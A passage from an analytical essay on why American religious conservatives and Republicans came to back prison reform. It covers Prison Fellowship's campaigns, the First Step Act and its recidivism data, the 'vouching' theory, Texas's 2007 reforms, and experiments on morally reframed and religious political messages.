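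Second Chance Month, which Prison Fellowship launched in April 2017, required less of churches than lobbying did. April suited the event because it often includes Easter and has the anniversaries of the Second Chance Act and of Colson's death. Churches held services on redemption and prayed for former prisoners and their families. Supporters ran five-kilometer races, in some cases while inmates ran inside nearby prisons. DeRoche told Christianity Today (2017) that a second chance "is what we're all offered in Christ" and should be available to others. He also made a secular case, saying that America was a nation of second chances and should not treat people as less than human because they had once committed a crime.

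About 77 organizations took part in the campaign's first year, and Prison Fellowship now counts more than 1,000 partners. The Senate and several states passed resolutions recognizing the month. But the organizers told partners that taking part did not commit them to any law or policy, which made it easy for cautious pastors and employers to join. The number of partners is therefore a poor measure of how many wanted shorter sentences.

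The Justice Declaration, also from 2017, went further by calling for punishment in proportion to the crime, better prison conditions, and second chances after release. Prison Fellowship issued it with the National Association of Evangelicals, the Southern Baptist commission and the Colson Center for Christian Worldview, and invited other Christians to sign. In presenting it, Prison Fellowship quotes the Letter to the Hebrews on remembering those in prison and Isaiah's command to "seek justice, correct oppression." Mercy alone might lead a Christian to visit a prisoner serving too long a sentence, but Isaiah's command also gives a reason to ask legislators to change a sentence that seems unjust.

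Prison Fellowship says that more than 4,700 Christians and faith leaders have signed the Declaration, and that it will deliver the document to the president when the number reaches 10,000. In 1997, Justice Fellowship brought 30,000 signatures to the Capitol in support of prisoners' right to worship. The comparison is rough, since an online statement with no vote approaching is less urgent than a petition against a bill. Still, the difference is consistent with the survey. Evangelical leaders' views on sentencing had shifted somewhat by 2017, but there is much less evidence that their congregations' views had.

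### How sentencing got into the First Step Act

The First Step Act, which President Donald Trump signed in December 2018, combined changes inside federal prisons with changes to sentencing. Prison Fellowship had an obvious interest in the changes inside prisons. Heather Rice-Minus, a vice president of the ministry, explains in *How the Last Bipartisan Issue in Congress Continues to Draw Support* (2019) that the bill was naturally a priority because the ministry both provided prison programs and advocated for them. She notes that 16,000 federal prisoners were waiting for a basic literacy class, and argues that religious and community groups could provide more programs at little or no cost to the government.

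Rice-Minus's example is the Prison Fellowship Academy, a 500-hour course that covers addiction, life skills and criminal thinking. It is voluntary, open to people of any faith and paid for by donors, so it avoids the legal trouble that InnerChange had in Iowa. She says its success proves that such partnerships reduce recidivism, but she cites no evaluation, and InnerChange's history is a good reason to ask for one.

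The law requires the federal Bureau of Prisons to assess each prisoner's risk of reoffending and to offer programs that might reduce it. Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days they take part, and they can use the credit to move earlier to a halfway house, home confinement or supervised release. Convictions for many violent, sexual and other serious offenses disqualify a prisoner from earning these credits. A prisoner with a medium or high risk score has to ask the warden for permission to use them.

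The other changes affected the length of sentences more directly. PolicyRisk, a website that summarizes legislation, lists the main ones. People sentenced for crack offenses before 2010 could ask a court to apply the Fair Sentencing Act to them. Judges could sentence more defendants below the mandatory minimum. Sick and elderly prisoners, among others, could ask a court for compassionate release even if the Bureau did not ask for them. The First Step Act also renewed the Second Chance Act's grants.

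The sentencing changes came largely from Grassley's stalled bill, which the negotiators used as the basis for an agreement. Prison Fellowship had supported that bill since 2015, although the sentencing changes did nothing for its own programs. That support is better evidence of principle than its support for more classes and volunteers. Rice-Minus says that Prison Fellowship and other groups "worked around the clock" to overcome resistance to the changes.

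She calls the people resisting them "vocal anti-reform opponents" and does not explain their case. The best known was Tom Cotton, a Republican senator from Arkansas, who argued that the bill would let dangerous criminals out early. That argument deserves an answer, because a man in prison can't rob anyone outside it. If he leaves six months early, the public loses six months of protection, and even a very good reentry program might not make up for that. A conservative who takes the retributive view of punishment, as many evangelicals do, could also object that a judge's sentence is what the offender deserves and that he should not be able to shorten it by attending classes.

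Supporters could reply that nearly all of these prisoners would be released anyway, and that a few more months in prison would do little good if they came out unable to read or find work. Someone who believes punishment should be proportionate can also object that many of the original sentences were longer than the offender deserved. The exclusions for violent and sexual offenses partly addressed Cotton's objection, but they left out many people to whom the argument from redemption applies just as well. A few religious groups also opposed the final bill, although Rice-Minus says that religious groups supported earlier versions almost unanimously.

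Religious leaders had good access to the White House during this period. In March 2018 DeRoche and James Ackerman, the president of Prison Fellowship, met Vice President Mike Pence, an evangelical. Days later, Trump proclaimed April to be Second Chance Month. In August he held a meeting on criminal justice with pastors, most of them Black and from charismatic or Pentecostal-leaning churches (Loftus 2018). One of them, John Gray of South Carolina, told CNN afterwards that "sitting at the table does not mean agreement."

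Prison Fellowship's own account of its lobbying is specific and believable. It organized a letter that over 40 other organizations signed, arranged meetings between pastors and their senators, placed opinion articles, and had its volunteers write and call at important moments. The account doesn't establish how many votes this changed. Unlike Jenness and Smyth's judgment on the prison rape law, it comes from a Prison Fellowship official, and she also credits law enforcement and civil rights groups. Christianity Today, a sympathetic magazine, wrote in 2016 that the ministry "claims credit" for several federal laws. It seems safe to say that religious conservatives helped make the First Step Act acceptable to Republicans, but not that it would have failed without them.

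### Releases and recidivism under the Act

The First Step Act's new way of calculating time off for good behavior soon led to the release of 3,100 prisoners, according to Christianity Today. The Bureau of Prisons counted 44,673 people released under the Act between 2020 and January 2024, a figure used in *First Step Act* (Bhati 2024), an analysis for the Council on Criminal Justice, a research organization.

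Most people released under the First Step Act did not get out much earlier. Those released in 2023 had served 82.1 percent of their sentences, compared with 89.7 percent for similar people before the Act, according to a report by Bhati described in Criminal Legal News. On a five-year sentence, this means leaving after about 49 months instead of 54.

The Bureau says that 9.7 percent of the people released under the Act have been arrested again or returned to federal prison. Among everyone it released in 2019, the figure was 44.8 percent. The Sentencing Project, which campaigns for shorter sentences, made a similar comparison and admitted that it was not exact.

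It is very misleading, because the people released under the Act are not a random group. The law favors prisoners with low risk scores and excludes many of those with serious convictions. Many of the people released had also been out for a much shorter time, and someone who left prison three months ago has had little chance to be arrested. Bhati therefore estimated the recidivism rate for earlier prisoners with the same risk scores who had been free for the same length of time, and got 21.5 percent. Accounting for these two differences removed about two thirds of the apparent benefit.

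A rate of 9.7 percent is still less than half of 21.5 percent, but Bhati doubts that the Act's programs could have had so large an effect. Only about 54 percent of the people released had completed one or more of the programs meant to reduce reoffending, and those who had may have been the most motivated. The pandemic also disrupted the police and the courts, so some offenses may never have led to an arrest. Bhati had to work from published totals without records of individual prisoners, and he says his figures should not be read as an evaluation of the law.

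In January 2026, GAO reported that under the Bureau's rules, a prisoner can earn time credits without attending any program, for instance when none is available, as long as he has not refused one or otherwise lost his eligibility. Early release under the Act is therefore poor evidence that someone has had any help. GAO also found errors in the Bureau's records of who took part in programs. The Justice Department had not been able to report fully on recidivism because too little time had passed, and its duty to report to Congress each year expired in 2025.

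In May 2026, the department's inspector general reported "several significant issues" in how the Bureau had used $1.23 billion of First Step Act funds and made seven recommendations, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation.

The figures allow a rough answer to Cotton. About 4,300 of the people released under the Act had been arrested or sent back by early 2024, and some of those arrests presumably came in months when the person would otherwise have been in prison. That is a real harm, and comparing recidivism rates does not remove it. But Bhati's highest estimate is 7,097 arrests over four years, or about 0.03 percent of all arrests in the country. Nearly a third of the recidivism through 2022 was for breaking supervision rules, such as missing an appointment, rather than for new crimes. Tens of thousands of people also spent less time in prison. How to weigh that benefit against the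 harm depends partly on whether one thinks the original sentences were just, which cannot be determined from recidivism figures.

The Act also applied only to federal prisoners, about a tenth of the total. Any larger change had to come from the states, where conservatives had started earlier and had often emphasized cost more than redemption. Republican support for the federal law was not secure, and some candidates called for its repeal during the 2024 campaign. WORLD's *Prison reform and campaign 2024* defended the law on Christian grounds.

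## Why conservatives changed position on prisons, and how long the change lasted

In the 1992 presidential campaign, George H. W. Bush boasted of his war on drugs, and Bill Clinton flew home to Arkansas for the execution of a mentally disabled man. By 2015, several Republicans running for president, including Jeb Bush, Rick Perry and John Kasich, had publicly backed criminal justice reform. Religious conservatives had been asking for this change since the 1970s. But between the two campaigns, crime fell, prisons became very expensive and Republicans grew more hostile to government, and any of these might explain the change without religion.

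### How trusted conservatives made reform acceptable

The political scientists David Dagan and Steven Teles describe the conservative shift on prisons in their book *Prison Break*, which draws on interviews with Republican politicians, activists and reformers. According to the publisher's description, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Prison Break* (2016), they argue that the shift "is not primarily about money."

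For years, conservatives overlooked evidence that prisons were costly and that many released prisoners soon returned. In their journal article *The Social Construction of Policy Feedback* (2015), Dagan and Teles argue that politicians in a polarized party will look at such evidence only after leaders on their own side have assured them that the conclusion is acceptable. They call this identity vouching, a term they borrow from the Yale law professor Dan Kahan and his colleagues. A legislator may suspect a liberal trick if the ACLU tells him that sentences are too long, but he can agree without seeming to change sides if he hears it from a man who has spent decades fighting abortion.

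Dagan and Teles (2015), in *How Conservatives Turned Against Mass Incarceration*, write that other conservatives long thought Colson eccentric about prisons but could not dismiss him, because he was strictly orthodox on abortion and gay rights. Nolan's advantage was his friendships, many of which went back to Ronald Reagan's campaigns and the youth group Young Americans for Freedom. He first asked friends for small favors, such as a phone call or a written endorsement. Some later made larger commitments and brought in friends of their own.

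In 1993 Grover Norquist, the anti-tax campaigner, urged conservatives to use crime as an election issue in place of the Cold War. Later, people he respected kept bringing him ideas for reform, among them David Keene, who led the American Conservative Union. "When Dave Keene would say, 'What about this?' I'm willing to listen," Norquist told Dagan and Teles.

After the 2004 election, Norquist and Keene separately urged Nolan to bring the different kinds of conservatives together. According to The Marshall Project, he started hosting occasional private lunches where libertarians from the Cato Institute met social conservatives from the Family Research Council and lawyers from the Federalist Society. They discussed policy and how to make reform respectable. Keene said they also wanted to discourage other conservatives from exploiting the issue. They found that they all disliked arrogant government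 and the harm it did to individual freedom and responsibility.

By 2010 Colson and Nolan had won over Newt Gingrich, who had championed tough punishment as a leader of the House Republicans. Gingrich said that the two men "were absolutely central certainly in my case." When he ran for president in 2012, none of his rivals used his new position against him, according to Washington Monthly's *The Conservative War on Prisons* (2012). That year's Republican platform said that prisons should try to rehabilitate people as well as punish them.

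Much of this evidence is weak because it comes from the converts themselves, who would probably rather credit a wise friend than an opinion poll for changing their minds. Heather Schoenfeld of Northwestern University argues in Washington Monthly's *How Do You Get Ideologues to Change Their Minds* (2016) that Dagan and Teles may have overestimated how far support for reform had spread, because they mainly interviewed conservatives who had come to support it. Her own research in Florida suggested that it had spread unevenly. The silence of Gingrich's rivals is better evidence than the interviews, since they badly wanted to beat him and must have thought the attack would not work.

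### Right on Crime

The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a free-market think tank in Austin, launched the Right on Crime campaign in 2010. Marc Levin, who ran the foundation's criminal justice work, thought of the name. Nolan recruited most of the prominent supporters, including Edwin Meese, Reagan's attorney general, and William Bennett, who had led the war on drugs under George H. W. Bush.

Levin and Nolan were tired of assembling a new group of famous conservatives for every bill, so they asked supporters to sign a single statement of principles. These included limited government, individual liberty, value for money, a chance for rehabilitation and a voice for crime victims. The campaign could then use the signers' names for each new bill without asking them again. Nolan compared this to Henry Ford's assembly line.

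This made vouching much easier, but a legislator could infer less from each name, because someone who had signed a statement in favor of liberty and rehabilitation had not necessarily read the bill his name was helping to pass. Many state legislators have little staff and no time to study sentencing, though, so they might not have looked at more than a list of trusted names anyway. Nolan also worked within the American Legislative Exchange Council, which supplies conservative legislators with model bills. In the 1990s the council had promoted "three strikes" laws, which impose very long sentences for a third offense, but by 2015 it was distributing bills to reduce imprisonment.

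Foundations outside the conservative movement paid for some of this. The Pew Charitable Trusts, a large centrist foundation, supported Nolan's and Levin's advocacy and sent experts to help states write their laws. It also hired a conservative pollster to test which messages would work. The openly liberal Public Welfare Foundation made grants to Justice Fellowship and to the Texas foundation. Seema Gajwani, who ran its criminal justice program, said of the conservatives, "They use different words, which is what we want them to do." The funders largely left the wording to the people they funded and did not seek credit. Dagan and Teles think this was essential, because conservatives had to see the cause as their own.

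### What the other explanations predict

The main rival explanation is money. Hadar Aviram, a law professor in California, argues in *Cheap on Crime* that the 2008 financial crisis showed the country could not afford to keep so many people in prison, and so allowed politicians to change course. She calls the resulting style of politics "humonetarianism." A review of the book quotes her definition of the term as a set of arguments, strategies and policies whose whole purpose is "cost-saving and financial prudence." In an interview with Points, a history blog, she noted that the number of US inmates fell in 2009 for the first time in almost 40 years.

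Falling crime gave politicians more freedom to change position. In 1994, 37 percent of Americans called crime the country's most important problem, and by 2012 only 2 percent did. After September 11, 2001, voters worried about terrorism instead, and Clinton had already shown that Democrats could be just as harsh as Republicans. Republicans therefore had much less to lose by dropping the issue than they would have had in 1988.

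Republicans also became more suspicious of government, and a younger generation was less willing to exempt the police and prisons from that suspicion. According to Reason's *Conservatives Against Incarceration*, Prison Fellowship's cause had little support until the Tea Party, the anti-government movement that began in 2009, made conservatives receptive to it.

Finally, some conservatives had personal experience of prison. Colson and Nolan had served time, and Keene's son received a ten-year sentence for a road-rage shooting. Reason's review extends this explanation to whole communities. Between 2000 and 2009 the incarceration rate fell for African Americans and rose for whites, probably because of mandatory sentences for methamphetamine. The reviewer thinks it natural that Republican states reconsidered drug laws once those laws were imprisoning their own people, but gives no evidence that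 legislators acted for this reason.

These explanations make different predictions about when and where reform should have happened.

| Explanation | When reform should come | Where it should come |
|---|---|---|
| Saving money | When budgets are short | States with the worst deficits, whichever party governs |
| Falling crime | Once voters stop worrying about crime | Most of the country |
| Distrust of government | As anti-government Republicans gain power | Republican states |
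| Personal experience | After prison affects influential people or their voters | Wherever those people live or have influence |
| Vouching | After respected conservatives endorse reform | Wherever legislators trust them |

### Texas in 2007

Texas is a good place to test explanations for the change because it adopted reforms early and was an unlikely state to do so. It executed more people than any other state, and between 1987 and 2000 it added more than 100,000 prison cells.

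The change began after Republicans won the state House in 2003, which gave them full control of Texas politics. Activists at the ACLU of Texas saw an opportunity. In a strategy paper, they observed that Republicans could support reforms that Democrats were afraid to back, and that some Republicans wanted a way to stand out within their party. That year Ray Allen, a Republican working with one of these activists, sponsored a bill to reduce basic drug possession from a felony to a misdemeanor, and a compromise version passed.

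Jerry Madden took over Allen's committee in 2005. He was a reliable conservative who knew little about prisons, and the Republican speaker, Tom Craddick, told him not to build more. Madden and John Whitmire, a Democratic senator, proposed shorter maximum probation terms, so that each officer would have fewer people to supervise and could supervise them better. Governor Perry vetoed the plan because prosecutors objected.

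By 2007 the prisons were over capacity, and analysts expected another 14,000 inmates within five years. The legislature passed a revised probation bill and put about $240 million into programs to reduce reoffending. The programs included addiction treatment and short lockup stays for people who broke probation rules and would otherwise have gone to prison. Perry accepted the plan this time.

Texas had a budget surplus that year and the recession had not yet begun, so a fiscal crisis cannot explain the decision. Cost still mattered, since Craddick was a fiscal conservative and new prisons would have been a poor use of money even in a good year. But Texas had built prisons in the 1990s even though they were expensive then too, so something must have made Republicans more willing to consider the cost.

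Secure control of the state probably explains much of the change. A party that expects to win anyway has less need to frighten voters about crime, and it can no longer blame the other party for the cost of prisons. In Cato Unbound's *The Politics of Prison* (2016), Peter Moskos summarizes Teles's view that conservatives in this position can judge prisons on "cost, effectiveness, and even morality." Crime had fallen across the country, which made this easier but cannot explain why Texas moved before other states. Republican distrust of government is a better explanation, although Texas acted two years before the Tea Party existed.

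Vouching explains the Texas vote less well than *Prison Break* might suggest. Right on Crime did not exist until 2010, and Gingrich had not changed his mind by the time of the vote. Colson had some indirect influence through Tim Dunn, a wealthy oilman who heard his radio broadcasts and in 2005 paid for the Texas foundation to hire a criminal justice expert. According to The Marshall Project, the foundation later helped convert Perry. But the men who wrote the law seem to have been thinking mainly about crowded prisons and the cost of new ones.

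Vouching mattered more in the next stage, when Madden and Levin traveled to other states to describe what Texas had done. Nobody could accuse them of being soft on crime. Vikrant Reddy, formerly of the Texas foundation, said nobody would listen to a story about prison reform in Vermont. Their account somewhat overstated Texas's success. Texas closed three prisons between 2011 and 2013, but it had started with the largest and fastest-growing prison population in the country, so it could release hundreds of minor offenders at little risk.

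Dagan and Teles list five more states with reforms under Republican legislatures: South Carolina in 2010, North Carolina and Louisiana in 2011, Georgia in 2012 and 2013, and Mississippi in 2014. All five acted after both the financial crisis and Texas's emergence as a model, so the dates cannot settle the argument with Aviram. Her explanation fits California better, a Democratic state with severe budget problems. In *The Correctional Hunger Games*, Aviram (2016) treats the state's transfer of prisoners from state to county custody as part of a wider effort to cut prison costs in the recession. But a court had also ordered California to reduce overcrowding, so money was not the only pressure.

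Nolan has said that for many conservatives, saving money was "ancillary" to human dignity. This is believable for the people at his lunches. Norquist, who cared about taxes more than almost anyone, thought prison spending was "pennies" next to pensions and health care, but said it was "a huge lever" for state legislators, whose budgets are much smaller. Nolan's group recognized this and gave state officials the argument about savings. Reason's reviewer finds that cost and failure were prominent motives for the legislators who led the reforms, and criticizes Dagan and Teles for treating them as secondary.

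Both sides of the dispute seem partly right, because they are describing different people. Moral and religious conviction explains why Colson and Nolan worked on prisons for decades when there was nothing to gain from it, while the cost of prisons explains more about why legislators finally voted with them.

Dagan and Teles doubt that other campaigns could easily repeat this success. No group at the core of the Republican Party depended on long prison sentences the way oil companies depend on drilling. Reformers could also present their cause as a way to limit government. Dagan and Teles expect the method to fail on issues that need more regulation or spending, such as health insurance and global warming.

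### Did ordinary believers change their minds?

Most of this evidence concerns a few dozen leaders. Dagan and Teles, like Griffith, think that meeting prisoners changed many of the volunteers, but people who volunteer to visit prisons are likely to be more sympathetic than their neighbors to begin with.

LifeWay Research found little advocacy among white pastors in 2016, which suggests that the volunteers had not persuaded their churches to join them. The evidence is limited, because Christianity Today did not report how many pastors LifeWay had asked or who had paid for the survey. LifeWay also asked about what pastors did, and a pastor may favor shorter sentences without campaigning for them.

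The fall in public concern about crime could have let politicians change position even if voters had not. Voters who stopped naming crime as the country's biggest problem may have stopped thinking about it without becoming more merciful. Such voters would not punish a legislator for shortening sentences, but they might go back to their old opinion if crime rose.

Nebraska's experience with the death penalty suggests that legislators could go much further on reform than their voters wanted. In May 2015 the state's conservative legislature abolished capital punishment over the governor's veto, with exactly the votes needed to override. Nolan had lobbied Republican senators there and called the result "a pivot point." In November 2016 Nebraska's voters restored the death penalty by a wide margin. The vote does not show what evangelicals thought, but Griffith has said they are much more likely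 than other Americans to support executions.

Griffith believes, according to Daniel Williams's review of his book in Christianity Today, that most white evangelicals would need something like a second religious conversion before they could see the criminal justice system itself as unjust. Williams is more hopeful. He argues that evangelicals could keep their beliefs about personal sin and still object to unfair laws, since the apostle Paul preached in prisons he knew to be unfair.

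### Minor offenders, race and long sentences

The state reforms mostly helped people convicted of minor crimes. Critics on the left thought this was too little, and some feared the reforms would make larger changes harder. Schoenfeld's review cites the political scientist Marie Gottschalk, who argues in her book *Caught* that a campaign focused on costs is unlikely to reduce imprisonment much.

Arithmetic supports Gottschalk's argument, since a man who serves 20 years takes up as much prison space as 20 people who serve one year each. A state can therefore divert many shoplifters and drug users and still have full prisons if it doesn't shorten the longest sentences. One sponsor of a March 2015 conference in Washington, which Nolan and Gingrich helped host, wanted to halve the prison population in ten years. Senator Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, told the audience that this would mean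 releasing people guilty of more serious crimes, including some legally classified as violent, but nobody seemed to want to discuss it. Nolan thought a 30 percent cut was a more realistic goal.

Reformers also disagreed about what to do with the savings. The idea of "justice reinvestment" came from George Soros's Open Society Institute, which wanted to move money from prisons to schools, clinics and parks in the neighborhoods that many prisoners came from. When states adopted the idea with Pew's help, most of the money went to probation, drug treatment and other parts of the criminal justice system. A group that included leaders of the ACLU and the Sentencing Project complained about this and about how little the reforms had reduced imprisonment.

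Race caused the sharpest disagreement. The legal scholar Michelle Alexander argued in *The New Jim Crow* (2010) that mass imprisonment became a way of controlling poor Black communities, whether or not anyone intended it. She found religious conservatives more willing than many liberal politicians to consider the problem's moral side, but she considered piecemeal reforms "utterly insufficient." She did not want to put the people who had built the system in charge of repairing it. Schoenfeld worried that calling prisons a bad investment would let politicians avoid responsibility for the harm they had done.

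Nolan replied that it was counterproductive to begin by "punching people in the face" with accusations of racism. But he accepted some blame on behalf of conservatives, saying their rhetoric had helped create a climate in which government could overreach. His view fits the theory of vouching, because a legislator who must first confess to racism can't tell himself he is only applying his old principles to a new subject.

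The reformers' best reply is that only smaller gains were available. Alexander conceded that some people would serve a few years instead of more than ten, and that some children would know their parents as a result. Dagan and Teles also thought the reforms had clearly improved policy in the states that adopted them. Their *Unlikely Allies in Prison Reform* reports that the U.S. prison population fell every year from 2009 through 2012, although not all of the decline was due to conservatives.

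This reply is less convincing if helping minor offenders makes it harder to help serious offenders later. Reformers have argued since the middle of the twentieth century that prisons should be for violent people, and that argument makes long sentences for violent crimes look reasonable. Belief in redemption does not justify limiting reform to minor offenders.

### After 2020

Several people had warned that the change might not last. Aviram's *Humonetarianism* (2010) predicted a return to harsh punishment once public finances improved. Nolan told The Marshall Project in 2015 that reformers were "one bad incident away" from losing their gains. Pacific Standard's *Are Conservatives Really Ready for Comprehensive Criminal Justice Reform?* called the consensus "far more fragile than Dagan and Teles suggest" and pointed to Donald Trump's campaign, which began by attacking Mexican immigrants as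 criminals. In November 2016, Moskos was already describing conservative interest in smaller prisons as having lasted "for a brief while."

He was too pessimistic about the next few years. Trump signed the First Step Act in 2018 after the Senate passed it 87 to 12. In *Are We Still Cheap on Crime?*, Aviram (2020) found that reform had slowed in some respects under Trump but continued in others, including in the states. This also counts against the simplest version of her earlier theory, because the economy had recovered from the recession by then and no general backlash had followed.

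Rising crime was a harder test of conservative support for reform. Homicides rose by nearly 30 percent in 2020, the largest one-year increase on record, and Republicans again made crime a major election issue. Ron DeSantis had voted for an early version of the First Step Act as a congressman, but in 2023, as governor of Florida, he called it a "jailbreak bill" and promised to seek its repeal if he became president.

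Louisiana went further in 2024, when it abolished parole for almost everyone who committed a crime after that summer and required prisoners to serve at least 85 percent of their sentences. It did so even though it was one of the six states on Dagan and Teles's list and Right on Crime had a year-round operation there by 2023. Louisiana may not be typical of the country, but it shows that a network of trusted conservatives could not always protect reform once voters were worried about crime again. State budgets had also recovered quickly from the pandemic, so Aviram could say that her prediction had come true late.

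Trump's second administration has acted both for and against criminal justice reform. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, he ordered the Justice Department to seek the death penalty more often. His administration later cut off funding for the center that helps prisons prevent rape. Yet in June 2025 the Bureau of Prisons said it would use the First Step Act and the Second Chance Act to move more prisoners into home confinement. The First Step Act was still in force in 2026, despite DeSantis's call to repeal it.

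The religious groups still support reform. Prison Fellowship counts the sentencing reforms among its achievements, and the National Association of Evangelicals still asks Congress to fund the Second Chance Act. More than 90 conservatives have signed Right on Crime's statement, including Kevin Roberts, the president of the Heritage Foundation, and Brooke Rollins, who joined Trump's cabinet in 2025. Supporting reform has not kept them from positions of influence on the right, but their signatures don't show how hard they would defend it if crime became the main issue in another election.

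## What experiments show about moral and religious messages

Colson appealed to both the Gospel and distrust of government, at a time when conservatives had other reasons to reconsider prisons. His record therefore cannot show how much the moral argument persuaded people. In an experiment, researchers can test an argument separately by randomly assigning people to read different messages and then asking everyone the same questions. A clear difference in the answers probably comes from the messages.

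Most of the relevant experiments are about the environment, which American conservatives have tended to see as a liberal cause, as they once saw prison reform.

### Moral foundations theory

Many of these experiments rely on moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt and other psychologists developed to explain why people disagree about right and wrong. *The moral roots of environmental attitudes* (Feinberg and Willer, 2013) summarizes the theory's five kinds of moral concern: care for people who might be harmed, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity, which covers what people find sacred or disgusting.

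A campaigner could use any of these to argue against a violent and filthy prison. He could describe the inmates' injuries (care) or point out that men in a better prison serve the same sentence in safety (fairness). He could say that the prison disgraces the country (loyalty), that guards who break the law undermine respect for it (authority), or that nobody should have to live in sewage (purity). Moral reframing means choosing the argument that fits the audience's values rather than the values of the cause's usual supporters.

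In surveys, conservatives give more weight than liberals to loyalty, authority and purity, and less to care and fairness. These results compare the two groups and do not mean that conservatives put purity above care. A conservative may find pollution more disgusting than a liberal does and still object to it mainly because it makes children ill.

### Purity and the environment

Feinberg and Willer suspected that environmental campaigners had been talking mainly to liberals. Their team rated 51 online videos and 232 newspaper opinion articles and found that these appealed to care more than to any other value. They then tested an alternative on 308 people recruited through Craigslist.

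One group read about the harm people were doing to nature, with pictures of tree stumps and a barren coral reef. A second group read that people had contaminated the environment and needed to purify it, with pictures of smog over a city, a person drinking dirty water and a forest full of garbage. The third group read a history of neckties. Everyone then answered questions about protecting the environment, their support for environmental laws and whether humans cause global warming.

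Conservatives who read the purity message scored 0.60 points higher on environmental attitudes than those who read the care message, and 0.39 points higher than those who read about neckties. For belief in global warming, the differences were 0.64 and 0.42. Their support for environmental laws was also higher after the purity message than after the care message, but the difference from the necktie text was small enough to be due to chance. Liberals' environmental attitudes were much the same whatever they read.

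The purity message made conservative readers feel more disgust, which partly explained the result. Feinberg and Willer also suggest that these readers may have assumed the writer was a fellow conservative. If so, the message worked a little like the vouching that Dagan and Teles describe among Republican politicians.

The experiment's results for conservatives are a statistical model's estimates for someone just to the right of the middle, at about 4.4 on a scale from 1 (extremely liberal) to 7 (extremely conservative). The average participant scored about 3.1. The results may not apply to a white evangelical who has voted Republican all his life. Participants also answered the questions right after the message, and they didn't have to do anything for the environment.

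### Reframing other issues

Feinberg and Willer (2015) tested whether campaigners reframe their arguments without prompting. They asked 93 liberals to write a case for same-sex marriage that would persuade conservatives, and offered successful writers entry into a $50 draw. Only 9 percent of the writers appealed to conservative values, and 34 percent contradicted those values, for example by telling readers that their religion should play no part in the country's laws. When 84 conservatives tried to persuade liberals that English should be the official language, only 8 percent appealed to liberal values.

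Four experiments then tested reframed arguments. Each participant read one article of roughly 260 to 350 words and rated statements about the policy on a five-point scale.

| Policy (number of participants) | Reframed argument | Audience | Compared with | Gain in support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obamacare (258) | Purity | Conservatives | Fairness argument | 0.38 |
| Military spending (306) | Fairness | Liberals | Loyalty and authority argument | 0.52 |
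| Same-sex marriage (261) | Loyalty | Conservatives | Fairness argument | 0.58 |
| Same-sex marriage (261) | Loyalty | Conservatives | Article on skiing | 0.52 |
| Official English (278) | Fairness | Liberals | Article on neckties | 0.42 |

These are large effects for one short article. The comparisons with skiing and neckties are the most useful because they show that the reframed argument gained support. In the other comparisons, the reframed argument might have looked good only because the usual one annoyed its readers.

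The loyalty argument described same-sex couples as proud and patriotic Americans. One possible drawback is that liberals who read it supported same-sex marriage less than liberals who read the fairness argument, though no less than those who read about skiing.

The purity argument for health insurance was more troubling. According to this argument, leaving people uninsured meant more unclean, infected and diseased Americans. A campaigner who used it might win votes for insurance while teaching voters to despise the uninsured. Colson asked Congress to protect prisoners because of their worth, so he probably would not have accepted a comparable argument for prison reform.

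Some participants had similar scruples. When Feinberg showed other people both versions of an argument, 64 percent of liberals and 85 percent of conservatives could tell which would persuade their political opponents better. A fifth of the liberals who could tell said they would not use that version.

### Replications and real behavior

Later studies have had mixed results. In the most encouraging early one, Kidwell, Farmer and Hardesty (2013) found that messages based on loyalty, authority and purity made conservatives more likely to recycle, and that the effect lasted 14 weeks. This is better evidence than a questionnaire, although recycling requires much less of a person than a political campaign does.

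Kim, Hammond and Milfont (2023), in *Do Environmental Messages Emphasising Binding Morals Promote Conservatives' Pro-Environmentalism?*, tested the three conservative values one at a time on 705 American adults. They published their plan in advance, so they could not choose a favorable analysis afterwards. In a pilot study, most readers had correctly identified the value behind each message. None of the three messages did more than an ordinary environmental message to narrow the gap between liberals and conservatives in their intentions to conserve or their interest in learning more.

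Kim and colleagues used short, plain messages, such as one that called for protecting nature "as a sign of loyalty to our country." They conclude that just adding such words may not be enough. Feinberg and Willer had used a longer article with disturbing pictures, so both results could be correct.

FORRT's *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*, an entry in a database of replications, records another failure. In 2026, Voit and colleagues repeated a well-known 2016 experiment on patriotic environmental messages. In two studies, appeals to conservative values did not bring conservatives' attitudes or intentions closer to liberals'.

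The largest test was more favorable. Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026), in *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*, randomly assigned 31,324 US residents to one of 17 climate messages or to no message. The purity message called America's natural monuments sacred and said that warming was spoiling the purity of the national parks. Participants who received it also wrote about whether the country should keep such places pure. Feinberg and Willer helped write this message, so the test was not an independent check on their work.

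The purity message raised a combined measure of financial support by 6 percentage points. The measure covered donations and promises to move money out of banks that invest in fossil fuels. Among Republicans the increase was 7 points, more than for any other message, and most of the others had little effect on them. Participants could donate real money to environmental organizations, and the purity message increased the average gift by about 7 percent of the maximum.

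A different message, which presented protecting the environment as patriotic, did the most to get people to write to their elected representatives. It raised the odds of writing by 27 percent, and the researchers delivered the letters. Goldwert and colleagues tried to find out whether any of the effects lasted, but only a quarter of the participants answered a second survey two weeks later, too few to tell.

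Guessing an audience's values can also go wrong. *Red, blue, and morally alike*, a June 2026 preprint by Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues, reports three experiments on climate messages with 3,455 people. The researchers asked participants what they valued instead of inferring it from their politics. Care and compassion was the top value for most liberals and most conservatives. Messages that matched a person's top value helped modestly across the political spectrum, but messages built on the wrong value backfired among moderates and conservatives.

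This result may help explain Colson's success. His case against prison rape was mostly about suffering and the duty to protect people from it, although the belief that prisoners bear God's image also fits the theory's idea of purity, because it makes them sacred. If conservatives already put care first, he needed to persuade them that prisoners were among the people they should care about, and could do so without recasting his concern as patriotism or disgust.

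### Religious messengers

None of the messages described so far made an explicitly religious argument. Feinberg and Willer noted that many Christian groups see environmental damage as a desecration of God's creation. They thought a message based on this belief might persuade religious people, but left it for others to test.

The Evangelical Immigration Table is a coalition of evangelical leaders that uses the Bible to argue for immigration reform. In a 2018 article, the political scientist Michele Margolis reported that its appeals made evangelicals more supportive of reform. Her study is probably the nearest experimental parallel to Colson's work, because trusted leaders were asking conservative believers to support a policy that many Republicans opposed. But it tested only one request on one issue, and people who give a more favorable answer in a survey may not later defend reform to their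 neighbors or their congressman.

Katharine Hayhoe, a climate scientist and an evangelical, worked with Brian Webb to survey students at Houghton College, an evangelical college in New York, before and after she lectured there. They reported in 2017 that more students accepted the evidence for climate change after the lecture. A 2019 study at three evangelical colleges found that a recording of the lecture also changed students' answers. This matters for a campaign because a recording can reach churches that the speaker cannot visit.

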